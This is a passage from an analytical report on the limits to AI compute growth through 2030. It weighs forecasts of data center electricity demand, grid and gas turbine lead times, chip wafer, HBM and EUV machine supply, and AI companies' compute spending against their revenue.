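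| Average power (GW) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026, all data centers | 55 | – | – | 108 |
| IEA, November 2026, all data centers | – | – | – | 114 |
| Gartner, June 2026, all data centers | 51 | 64 | 80 | over 137 |
| Gartner, June 2026, AI servers only | 11 | 20 | 29 | – |

The last row leaves out cooling and other overhead. If AI servers' share of that overhead is proportional to the electricity they use, AI needs about 30 GW in 2026. This is reasonably consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which imply 20 GW at the start of the year and 36 GW at the end.

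Gartner expects the electricity use of AI servers to grow 84% in 2026 and 48% in 2027. With more efficient chips, compute would grow about 2.6-fold in 2026 and 2.1-fold in 2027. Gartner's forecast for 2027 therefore implies roughly the same slowdown as Gerstner's.

The IEA's April forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, after 50% growth in 2025. Compute would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year. The IEA attributes the slowdown to shortages of energy equipment and chips.

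That forecast looks low compared with the agency's own satellite data. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's November study covers 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, and O'Sullivan describes them as under construction. Adding these sites to the 20 GW that AI chips needed at the end of 2025 would more than triple the total, even if nobody started another site before 2030. But some of their later phases may open after 2030, and data centers take time to fill with chips.

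The November report also projects 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade. If 90 GW of that went to AI, AI's capacity would grow about 1.4-fold a year from 2025, and compute would roughly double every year. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) similarly estimates that over 100 GW will be added in five years, about half of what companies have announced.

Capacity figures from different forecasters are hard to compare. Gartner puts data centers' "power demand" at 104 GW in 2025 and 290 GW in 2030, about twice the average power implied by its own figures for electricity use. Gartner is probably counting what the sites could draw at full load. But SemiAnalysis says the world had built about 50 GW of capacity by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Gartner's 104 GW a year later. Growth rates within a single forecast are safer to use.

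Forecasters have also raised their estimates. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast 980 TWh for 2030, and seven months later its forecast was at least 22% higher.

### Electricity is cheap compared with chips

Amazon has agreed to buy 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for 17 years, at a total cost of $18 billion, according to Galileo Research (2026). If Amazon takes the full amount around the clock, it will pay about $63 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1-gigawatt data center running at full load would spend about $550 million a year on electricity.

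The site itself would cost about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. If two-thirds of that pays for chips and other computing equipment that lasts five years, the equipment costs about $5.5 billion a year, ten times as much as the electricity. Doubling the electricity bill for a year would add about as much cost as leaving the equipment idle for five weeks.

The comparison is even more lopsided if the builder would otherwise lose revenue. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* discusses inference revenue of $100 million per megawatt a year, or $100 billion a year for a 1 GW site. Even at a tenth of that revenue, the site would earn enough in 20 days to pay for a year's electricity.

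AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other buyer of power. But in the short run, paying more for a turbine or transformer mostly takes it from another customer. Total supply grows only when manufacturers expand production, so lead times matter more than the price of electricity.

### Grid connections

Most builders would rather connect to the grid than run their own power plants. A data center takes two or three years to build, but the high-voltage line or substation that serves it takes roughly twice as long, according to O'Sullivan. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, cites lead times from the IEA's April report: two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

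The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI, but data centers cluster in a few places. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* projects that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. By Gartner's figures, data centers account for only about an eighth of that increase. But O'Sullivan reports that in several major markets, the data centers already announced would need more power than the local system supplies at its peak.

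Many of those projects will never be built. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Speculative applications still slow down the serious ones, because grid operators have to study them too. The IEA wants operators to manage connection queues more actively.

### Gas turbines and on-site power

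A builder that can't wait for the grid can generate power on site, usually from natural gas. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis called this the only near-term solution, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). The IEA is less convinced that on-site generation saves time, because turbines are scarce too.

Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. With a five-year wait, a large turbine ordered today would arrive at the end of 2031, so gas plants opening before 2030 depend mostly on turbines already ordered. Established manufacturers are wary of adding much capacity, and designing a new turbine takes seven to ten years.

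Some buyers have found other suppliers. SemiAnalysis counted at least 12 manufacturers with orders of more than 400 megawatts for gas power at US data centers. One of them, South Korea's Doosan, spent over a decade developing its turbine and is now supplying about 2 gigawatts to xAI. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells can also make up the shortfall, at a higher price.

On-site power plants need spare capacity, since a data center can't shut down whenever a turbine breaks or needs maintenance. Power use at AI data centers also swings by more than half their rated capacity within a second, and gas plants have trouble adjusting that quickly. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs.

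The extra capacity is affordable. In 2025, the head of the American power company NextEra put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, roughly three times the 2022 price. At that price, gas plants with 30% to 70% more capacity than a 1 GW data center needs would cost $3.1 billion to $4.1 billion in total, or 8% to 10% of the site's $41 billion cost. Fuel would be extra.

Developers have proposed about 70 GW of on-site power, nearly all of it in the United States, but currentclimatedp reports that only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, between an eighth and a quarter of the 120 GW of new capacity it expects by then. Most of the expansion would still depend on the grid.

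Utilities are also building gas plants for particular customers. Entergy plans ten plants totaling 6.7 GW in Louisiana for Meta's Hyperion, according to Galileo Research. These plants need the same scarce turbines, but they connect to the grid, so other plants can back them up.

### Solar and batteries

Solar power is growing much faster than data centers' electricity use. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will rise by more than 600 TWh a year, while the agency expects data centers' use to rise by about 100 TWh a year.

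A data center needs power day and night, but solar panels produce none at night. Averaged over the year, panels in sunny places produce about a quarter of their rated power, so a constant load of 1 GW needs at least 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometers. The site would also need batteries for the night and usually gas generators for long cloudy periods.

In *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, published in late 2024, Baranko and colleagues estimated that an off-grid system in the American Southwest could supply 90% of a data center's energy from solar for $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for off-grid gas. At 1 GW, the difference is about $200 million a year, which a company paying billions for chips could easily afford. They thought such a system could be running in about two years.

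Building a solar and battery system would take less time than the five-year wait for a large turbine, but no one has built one at gigawatt scale for a data center. SemiAnalysis considered solar and batteries years away from meaningful scale for AI. The main obstacles are probably land, permits and builders' reluctance to rely on an untried system to power tens of billions of dollars of chips. Panels and batteries are also useful on a smaller scale, because a site that runs partly on solar burns less gas.

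### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants run day and night, which suits data centers, but new ones won't be built in time to affect growth before 2030. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Together they cost around $35 billion and provide 2.2 GW, so each gigawatt cost over six times as much as it would from a gas plant at NextEra's price.

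Developers have therefore bought power from existing plants, as Amazon did at the Susquehanna nuclear plant. A contract like this can get one data center running sooner and keep an old reactor open longer. Unless the reactor would otherwise have closed, the contract adds nothing to the total supply, and other customers have to replace the power they lose.

According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, conditional deals between data center operators and small modular reactor projects have grown from 25 GW to 45 GW. Manufacturers would build these reactors largely in factories. Buyers can usually walk away if the reactors come late or cost too much, so for now the 45 GW is better evidence of how much power operators want in the 2030s than of how much they will get. One of Google's projects, with the reactor developer Kairos Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, is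 for just 50 MW.

### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in a suitable orbit gets nearly constant sunlight and needs no land or grid connection. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated that a gigawatt of orbital data centers would take 150 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). At that rate, supplying the 29 GW that AI needs in 2027 from orbit would take about 4,400 launches, or 12 a day for a year.

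AI chips fail often enough that large data centers keep technicians on site to replace them, but a failed chip in an orbital data center would probably stay broken. Satellites also have to radiate all their heat into space, which requires large panels. Patel doesn't expect meaningful deployment until after 2028. By then power on the ground may be scarcer and launches cheaper, but orbital data centers would still need chips from the same supply.

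### Pausing at peak hours

Grids need enough power plants to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year. American plants generate about 500 GW on average, but demand peaks at around 750 GW on hot summer afternoons, which leaves many plants idle most of the time. A data center that can reduce its demand during the busiest hours could use this spare capacity without requiring new plants.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much room this would free up. They took hourly demand in 22 regions that account for about 95% of the US peak, and added a constant new load to each one. Whenever the total exceeded the region's past seasonal peak, the new load had to cut back. They then calculated how much load the regions could add for a given amount of cutting back:

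| Share of yearly energy given up | Hours a year with some reduction | Room for new load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 177 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 366 | 126 GW |

In the first case, a data center loses the equivalent of 22 hours at full power each year. The average power reduction lasts under two hours, short enough for a battery to cover. Without batteries, the data center would lose 0.25% of its computing time, which is worth about $14 million a year for the equipment in a 1 GW site.

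US AI data centers needed about 14 GW at the end of 2025. If their demand keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, another 76 GW of spare capacity would last until early 2029, and the full 126 GW until late that year. But Norris and colleagues counted only power plants and left out limits on transmission lines, which often delay connections. Factories, electric cars and ordinary data centers will also use some of the spare capacity.

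The method works only if data centers can cut their power use on request. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. Training runs can pause after saving their progress, and an operator can send some customers' requests to another region. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth their own power swings, and these batteries could also supply power during peak hours.

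Utilities still have to offer connections on these terms. The IEA recommends faster connections for customers that agree to cut back. This may be the cheapest way to add power before 2030, because it relies mostly on rules and contracts, which can change faster than factories can build turbines.

### Spreading one training run over several sites

A very large training run may need more power than any one place can supply. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. A developer could split a 10 GW run among ten 1 GW sites, each located where the grid has spare capacity. The total power needed would stay the same, but no single region would have to supply it all.

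Training one model across several sites requires a very fast network. In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the model and trains on its own part of every batch, so the sites have to combine their corrections to the model before the next batch.

The required speed follows from Epoch AI's run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with about 41 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of corrections is 6.5×10¹⁴ bits. With ten sites, each has to send about 1.8 times that amount per batch. At 60 million tokens per batch, a six-month run has about 1.2 seconds for each one:

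1.8 × 6.5×10¹⁴ bits ÷ 1.2 seconds ≈ 10¹⁵ bits per second

That means each site would send a petabit per second and receive the same amount. One pair of optical fibers can carry around 30 terabits per second over long distances, so each link would need about 35 pairs. This is practical because cables often hold hundreds of fibers, although builders may need new routes and a lot of equipment along them. Larger batches or fewer bits per correction would lower the required data rate.

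Developers can also make the sites communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of chips train separately and combined their results only every 500 steps. The model was as good as one trained the usual way but needed about 500 times less communication. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest runs.

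Companies are already building such networks. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had added over 120,000 miles of fiber to link its AI data centers, including sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. Power at a single location is therefore unlikely to limit the largest training runs, but the total supply of power still could.

### Cancellations and local opposition

Residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise have become better at blocking data centers, as the 20 or more US cancellations in the first quarter of 2026 show. Some local governments have also temporarily banned new projects. TechInsights cites an April Bloomberg report that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 might be delayed or canceled.

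SemiAnalysis thinks such reports exaggerate the effect. In *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter*, it argues that the vast majority of the projects in question are highly speculative, and that unknown developers often announce large sites with unrealistic dates. It leaves unlikely projects out of its forecasts, so its numbers don't change when those projects are cancelled. It does report real delays, including one in April at an Oracle site in New Mexico, from causes such as labor shortages and late suppliers.

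This is a good reply for 2027, because a moratorium on new applications rarely stops a half-finished building, and a developer that one county rejects can try another. The reply is weaker for later years, since data centers that open in 2029 or 2030 still need sites, permits and power lines, and opponents can block all three. A count of canceled projects is also a poor measure of lost capacity, because one project could be a small server building and another a gigawatt campus.

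### What would settle the question

The dispute over 2027 should be largely settled within about a year. If most of SemiAnalysis's 40 campuses are running at full power by the end of 2027, Gerstner's forecast was too low. SemiAnalysis also argues that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could have more than 10 GW by then. SpaceX's largest site, Colossus 2, had less than 1 GW in August 2026. If SpaceX falls far short of 10 GW, that would be an early sign that SemiAnalysis's whole forecast may be too high.

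A low total wouldn't by itself show that power was the limit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the main shortage could move to chips and memory in 2027 or 2028. Power is the bottleneck if finished chips sit in warehouses while their owners wait for electricity, and chips are the bottleneck if buildings with working power connections stand half empty.

Turbine makers' deliveries and expansion plans will show how much gas power can be added in time for 2028 to 2030. The number of large data centers that get grid connections by agreeing to use less power at peak hours may matter even more. If utilities offer such terms widely by the end of 2027, existing plants could supply much of the power for the following two years.

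## Whether enough chips and memory can be made

If builders finish as much data center capacity in 2027 as SemiAnalysis expects, they may not get enough chips to fill it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn of a shortage of processors and memory, which would come mainly from the time it takes to build fabs. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, but a fab takes two to three years. Chip makers also started expanding late. TSMC's capital spending didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs.

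### What one gigawatt requires

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimated in March 2026 how much manufacturing it takes to fill a 1 GW data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Most of the processor wafers use TSMC's 3 nm process, and a few use the older 5 nm one (the numbers are names for manufacturing generations). The remaining wafers are for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, which manufacturers also stack to make HBM.

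| Product | Wafers | Passes through an EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm chips | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm chips and DRAM | 176,000 | 0.9 million |
| Total | 231,000 | 2 million |

Each pass prints one layer. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers. About 20 of them need EUV light, and older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print the rest. DRAM accounts for 170,000 of the wafers, but each DRAM wafer needs only about five EUV passes.

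An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with around $50 billion for the finished data center, so AI companies could afford to pay far more for the machines. The machines also keep working, so the same 3.5 can support another gigawatt of chips every year.

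### Processor wafers

AI chip designers are all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 use it, and so do many networking chips and ordinary processors installed alongside them. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected the 3 nm lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

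Their figures allow a rough check on whether there will be enough wafers. AI uses 60% of the 3 nm wafers TSMC starts in 2026, and smartphone chips take 437,000. If smartphone chips account for between three-quarters and all of the non-AI wafers, TSMC starts 1.1 to 1.5 million in total. AI then gets about 650,000 to 870,000, enough for 12 to 16 GW of Rubin chips.

SemiAnalysis forecasts about 32 GW of new AI capacity in 2027. Filling that with Rubin chips would take nearly 1.8 million wafers. Even with 86% of 3 nm output going to AI, TSMC would have to produce 40% to 90% more 3 nm wafers than in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use an older process, will fill part of the gap, but the calculation supports SemiAnalysis's view that chips could run short before data center buildings do.

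TSMC is now expanding quickly. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call, it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, up from at most $56 billion in its January plan. Analysts expect an average of $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under construction. These are its planned additions at 3 nm:

| New 3 nm fab | Start of volume production |
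|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan (additional fab) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its original target, so these fabs are a sign of how much it underestimated demand. They will contribute little in 2027, because output rises gradually after production starts. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, which gives phone makers an alternative to 3 nm.

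TSMC decides whether to build more fabs, and it has reason to be careful because it would be left with idle ones if AI demand fell. It has sent staff to check that American data centers are really under construction and will have power. In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their forecasts as TSMC adds capacity.

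### Advanced packaging

A few years ago, advanced packaging was the main shortage in the AI chip supply chain. Chiam and colleagues found in March that capacity was still tight but easing. TSMC sizes its packaging plants to match its wafer output, since any extra capacity would sit idle. When it runs short of packaging capacity, it can send work to specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor. Google and Amazon are also starting to use Intel's packaging method for some of their chips.

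Suppliers largely fixed the packaging shortage once they saw the demand, which is a reason for some doubt that the current shortage of wafers and memory will last. But packaging plants are much simpler than fabs, and manufacturers can expand them faster, so wafers and memory will probably take longer to catch up.

### Memory

The three HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also make most ordinary DRAM, so they can choose which of the two to produce. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, or nearly four times as much for the new HBM4 generation. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the memory bits demanded in 2026. At three to four times the area per bit, it would use 22% to 28% of the wafers.

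AI chips also need more memory with each generation. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. If HBM supply grew no faster than the number of chips, designers would have to choose between fewer chips and less memory on each.

Chipmakers can't simply replace high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with ordinary DRAM. A processor connects to memory along its edges, where space is limited. One HBM4 stack can move about 2.5 terabytes a second through about 12 millimeters of edge, while ordinary DRAM moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same space. With 20 to 40 times less data arriving, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

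The quickest way to get more HBM is to take DRAM capacity from phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues estimated how much memory a fall in consumer device sales would free up. The last column of the table converts this into HBM, assuming manufacturers used all the freed wafer area to make it.

| Fall in consumer shipments | Share of all DRAM freed | Increase in HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8–11% |
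| 25% | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 14% | 40–53% |

Even halving consumer sales would therefore increase the supply of HBM by only about 50%. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by 10% to 15% and thought memory makers had already planned for that. In the same month, Patel projected a much steeper fall in phone sales, from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. But most of the lost sales would be cheap phones with little memory, so the amount of memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than phone sales.

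Prices show that this reallocation is already under way. Patel put the price of ordinary DRAM at about $12 a gigabyte in March, compared with $3 to $4 a year earlier. That adds about $100 to the cost of the memory in a 12-gigabyte iPhone. He said Xiaomi and Oppo had cut production of their cheaper phones by half. Patel still expected prices to double again, which suggests that the memory released by phone makers is not enough to meet demand.

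High prices have also made ordinary DRAM more attractive to produce. HBM used to earn manufacturers much better margins, but by March the margins on ordinary DRAM were as high or higher, because buyers had agreed HBM prices before the shortage. To get more HBM, AI companies will probably have to pay more in new contracts.

New fabs would provide much more memory, but they take about two years to build. Patel said memory makers waited for prices to rise before starting construction, so the first fabs that add much supply won't open until late 2027 or 2028. Micron avoided part of the delay by buying an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

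Memory makers are investing heavily. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, ASML expects its sales of machines to memory makers to grow 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for machines used to make advanced processors. If the fabs for those machines open on time, the memory shortage should start to ease in 2028.

### EUV machines

Every new leading-edge fab needs EUV machines, which only ASML makes. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to make 30% more in 2027 and was considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 and then 110. If manufacturers used these machines only for AI chips, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, those made in 2026 would add about 19 GW to the world's yearly output of AI chips, those made in 2027 another 24 GW, and those made in 2028 another 31 GW.

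These figures are additions to what existing machines can produce. Patel estimated that chip makers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026. The table starts from 275 machines and assumes that ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year through 2029. It compares the machines' maximum output with the new power capacity AI would need for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | EUV machines at start of year | Maximum yearly output of AI chips | New AI capacity on trend | Share of EUV time needed |
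|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 GW | 16 GW | 20% |
| 2027 | 340 | 97 GW | 29 GW | 30% |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 GW | 52 GW | 43% |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 GW | 93 GW | 61% |
| 2030 | 680 | 194 GW | 168 GW | 87% |

On this estimate, a shortage of EUV machines can't stop the trend before 2029, although AI would have to double its share of the machines' time by 2028. By 2030, AI would leave almost no machine time for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, and in 2031 it would need more machines than exist. Patel likewise expects ASML to become the main bottleneck in 2028 or 2029. The trend in electricity use and spending also becomes implausible around then.

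The result depends on how fast the machines work. If upgrades let each machine process 30% more wafers, AI would need 47% of EUV time in 2029 instead of 61%. ASML is raising the power of its light sources and sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. It took in €3.3 billion from service and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026.

3D DRAM, a new way of building memory in vertical layers, could also make more bits with each pass, though Patel doesn't expect it until around the end of the decade. But Rubin Ultra's extra HBM will require more memory wafers per chip. Chip makers also use some EUV time for research, and a machine takes many months to ship, reassemble and test.

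ASML can't quickly double its output, because its suppliers would have to double theirs. One of them, the German company Zeiss, makes the mirrors, which need nearly perfect surfaces, and relies on a few highly trained workers. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million, so ASML and its suppliers could also lose a lot of money if they expand and the orders don't come.

But Patel's forecast of this limit has already proved too low. In March he thought ASML would make 80 machines in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later ASML was considering 110 for 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028.

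Some customers have also asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. These inquiries are not sales, and customers can still lower their forecasts before ASML delivers (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

### More compute from each wafer

Compute can keep growing under a limit in gigawatts because chips keep improving. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion, a 16-fold increase. Part of the increase comes from Rubin combining two large processor dies, while the A100 has one, so the gain per die is about eightfold.

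Lower-precision arithmetic has also made chips faster, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia designed the A100 mainly for 16-bit numbers, the H100 for 8-bit ones and Rubin for 4- and 6-bit ones. This method is the closest to its limit, because only two more halvings are possible between 4 bits and 1, and models may become less accurate long before then.

Larger packages help because data moves much faster inside a chip than between chips. TSMC already makes packages with five times the area of the largest die an EUV machine can print, and is developing packages with nine and 14 times the area of that die. But a package with twice as much silicon needs about twice as much wafer area. Larger packages therefore make each chip faster without increasing the arithmetic a wafer provides.

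Smaller transistors increase the computing power each wafer can provide. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025 and plans to start its next process, A14, in 2028. Transistors should keep shrinking through 2030, but lithography, which prints the circuit patterns on the wafer, has become more expensive. Patel estimates that its share of the cost of an advanced wafer has grown from 17% around 2014 to about 30%.

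Better networks and software can greatly increase the useful work a chip does. Patel says that when running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times as well as its previous generation, Hopper. The two generations use closely related manufacturing processes, and their peak arithmetic speeds differ by only a factor of two or three. The gain is for one kind of work at one speed, so it may not hold for AI compute in general.

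Reopening older production lines would add less compute than their wafer counts suggest, partly because each 7 nm die has less computing power. A large model therefore has to run on more chips and move more data between them. Patel thinks manufacturers might still use 7 nm lines for AI if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra power and cost.

### The surge in TPU shipments

The best evidence against an immediate chip shortage is that Google's TPU shipments, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying the company delivered TPU v7 chips in high volume to Google and Anthropic in the third quarter and began shipping a newer model, TPU 8i.

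Broadcom also expects its growth to last. It says it has secured the supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, and it expects revenue to double again to $230 billion in 2028. If customers get 40% more computing power per dollar each year, doubling revenue would mean 2.8-fold growth in compute, faster than the world trend.

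However, a single chip designer can grow this fast in a shortage by getting a larger share of the wafers. According to Patel, Google's TPU orders rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When Google later asked for more, TSMC said it could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. The 2026 surge therefore probably reflects wafers that Google had reserved in time, and is weak evidence that TSMC has spare capacity.

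Nvidia reserved its supply even earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, citing SemiAnalysis's estimates, said Nvidia would have over 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027. Nvidia and Broadcom can't both increase their shares, so Broadcom's forecast is better evidence about TPUs than about the world's total supply of AI chips. Broadcom's plans still make a sudden stop in growth unlikely in 2027.

### New fabs outside TSMC

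Intel and Samsung are the only other companies that can make chips close to TSMC's standard. Samsung will make some of Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, alongside TSMC, and has started supplying chips for Nvidia's data center products.

Intel is producing its Panther Lake PC processors in volume on its own 18A process. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) says that Intel prints some layers with ASML's newest type of EUV machine, which can draw finer patterns. TSMC doesn't plan to use these machines until 2030. Panther Lake isn't an AI data center chip, but it could still help the supply of AI chips a little. TSMC made some of Intel's earlier PC processors at 3 nm, so when Intel makes more of its PC processors itself, it frees TSMC wafers for AI.

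Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have a much larger project called Terafab. Musk has spoken of a fab that makes a million wafers a month, more than any company makes today on a single process. If these were 3 nm wafers with 20 EUV passes each, the fab would need about 400 EUV machines. That is more than all the world's chip makers have now combined, and about six times as many as ASML can make in 2026.

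Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would struggle to develop a competitive manufacturing process, which depends on decades of accumulated knowledge. TSMC may provide that knowledge. Wei said in October that the two sides were discussing ways to cooperate, but that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab. TSMC is also considering its own site in Texas. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain saw the call as a sign of TSMC's growing bargaining power.

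More fab owners would make AI companies less dependent on TSMC, and they could add clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made), which are the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027. Later in the decade, the limit is expected to be the supply of EUV machines. New fab owners would do less to ease that limit, because Intel, Samsung, Terafab and TSMC all have to buy from the same limited supply made by ASML.

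### China's separate supply

China can't buy EUV machines, so its chip makers use ASML's DUV machines and print the finest layers in several steps. This lets them make 7 nm chips, but it takes more work per wafer. Huawei partly compensates by joining two processor dies in one package. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

Chinese output is still small. The highest estimate of Huawei's production in 2025 is about 800,000 AI chips. Even if that estimate is right and each chip is as powerful as an H100, Huawei added only about 6% of the world's new AI compute that year.

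China is also trying to make its own lithography machines. Patel is confident that it will produce DUV machines without foreign parts by 2030. He guesses, with little confidence, that it could make around 100 a year. ASML plans to make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026.

Patel thinks China may have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many. ASML needed five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production. China is therefore unlikely to add much to the world's supply of AI chips before 2030, but it could become a major producer in the following decade if AI progress is slow enough to give it time.

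### Orders and construction starts

Chip makers' next few decisions will largely determine supply through 2030. A memory fab that breaks ground in 2027 could open in 2029, but one started in 2029 would open too late to add much supply by 2030. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron start several large fabs in 2027, memory is unlikely to remain the main constraint through the end of the decade. New HBM contracts will give an earlier sign. If buyers have to pay much more for HBM while ordinary DRAM stays expensive, taking memory from phones and PCs is no longer enough to meet AI demand.

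For processors, the most useful figure will be TSMC's capex for 2027. UBS forecasts $90 billion, about 45% more than in 2026. Spending close to that would suggest that TSMC believes its customers' forecasts. Most of the resulting wafers would arrive in 2028 or later.

ASML will update its long-term plans on June 10, 2027. If it commits to making well over 110 EUV machines in 2028 and customers place firm orders for 2029 and 2030, the limit in the table will move back. An increase from 110 to 140 machines, for example, would let chip makers produce another 9 GW of AI chips a year.

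## Whether demand and capital can pay for the expansion

Chip makers and power companies will keep expanding only if AI companies can keep paying them. Revenue from better AI helps pay for more compute, which is one reason *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) follows revenue closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors also pay for compute before the revenue arrives. Company accounts show how much compute this loop between revenue and compute can pay for today, but they can't show whether it is strong enough to accelerate AI progress.

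### Compute spending and revenue

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending per year | $40 billion (third quarter of 2026, annualized) | $50 billion (commitment for 2026) |
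| Yearly growth of compute spending | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| Annualized revenue | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $50 billion (late 2026) |
| Growth of revenue over a year | 12-fold (to the third quarter) | 3-fold (to August) |

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its costs. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that revenue rose 1,127% in the year to the third quarter, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose 382%. Compute therefore fell from about 150% of revenue to just under 60%. OpenAI spends about as much on compute as it earns in revenue, so it needs investors to pay for nearly everything else. The two companies' revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens that customers buy through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

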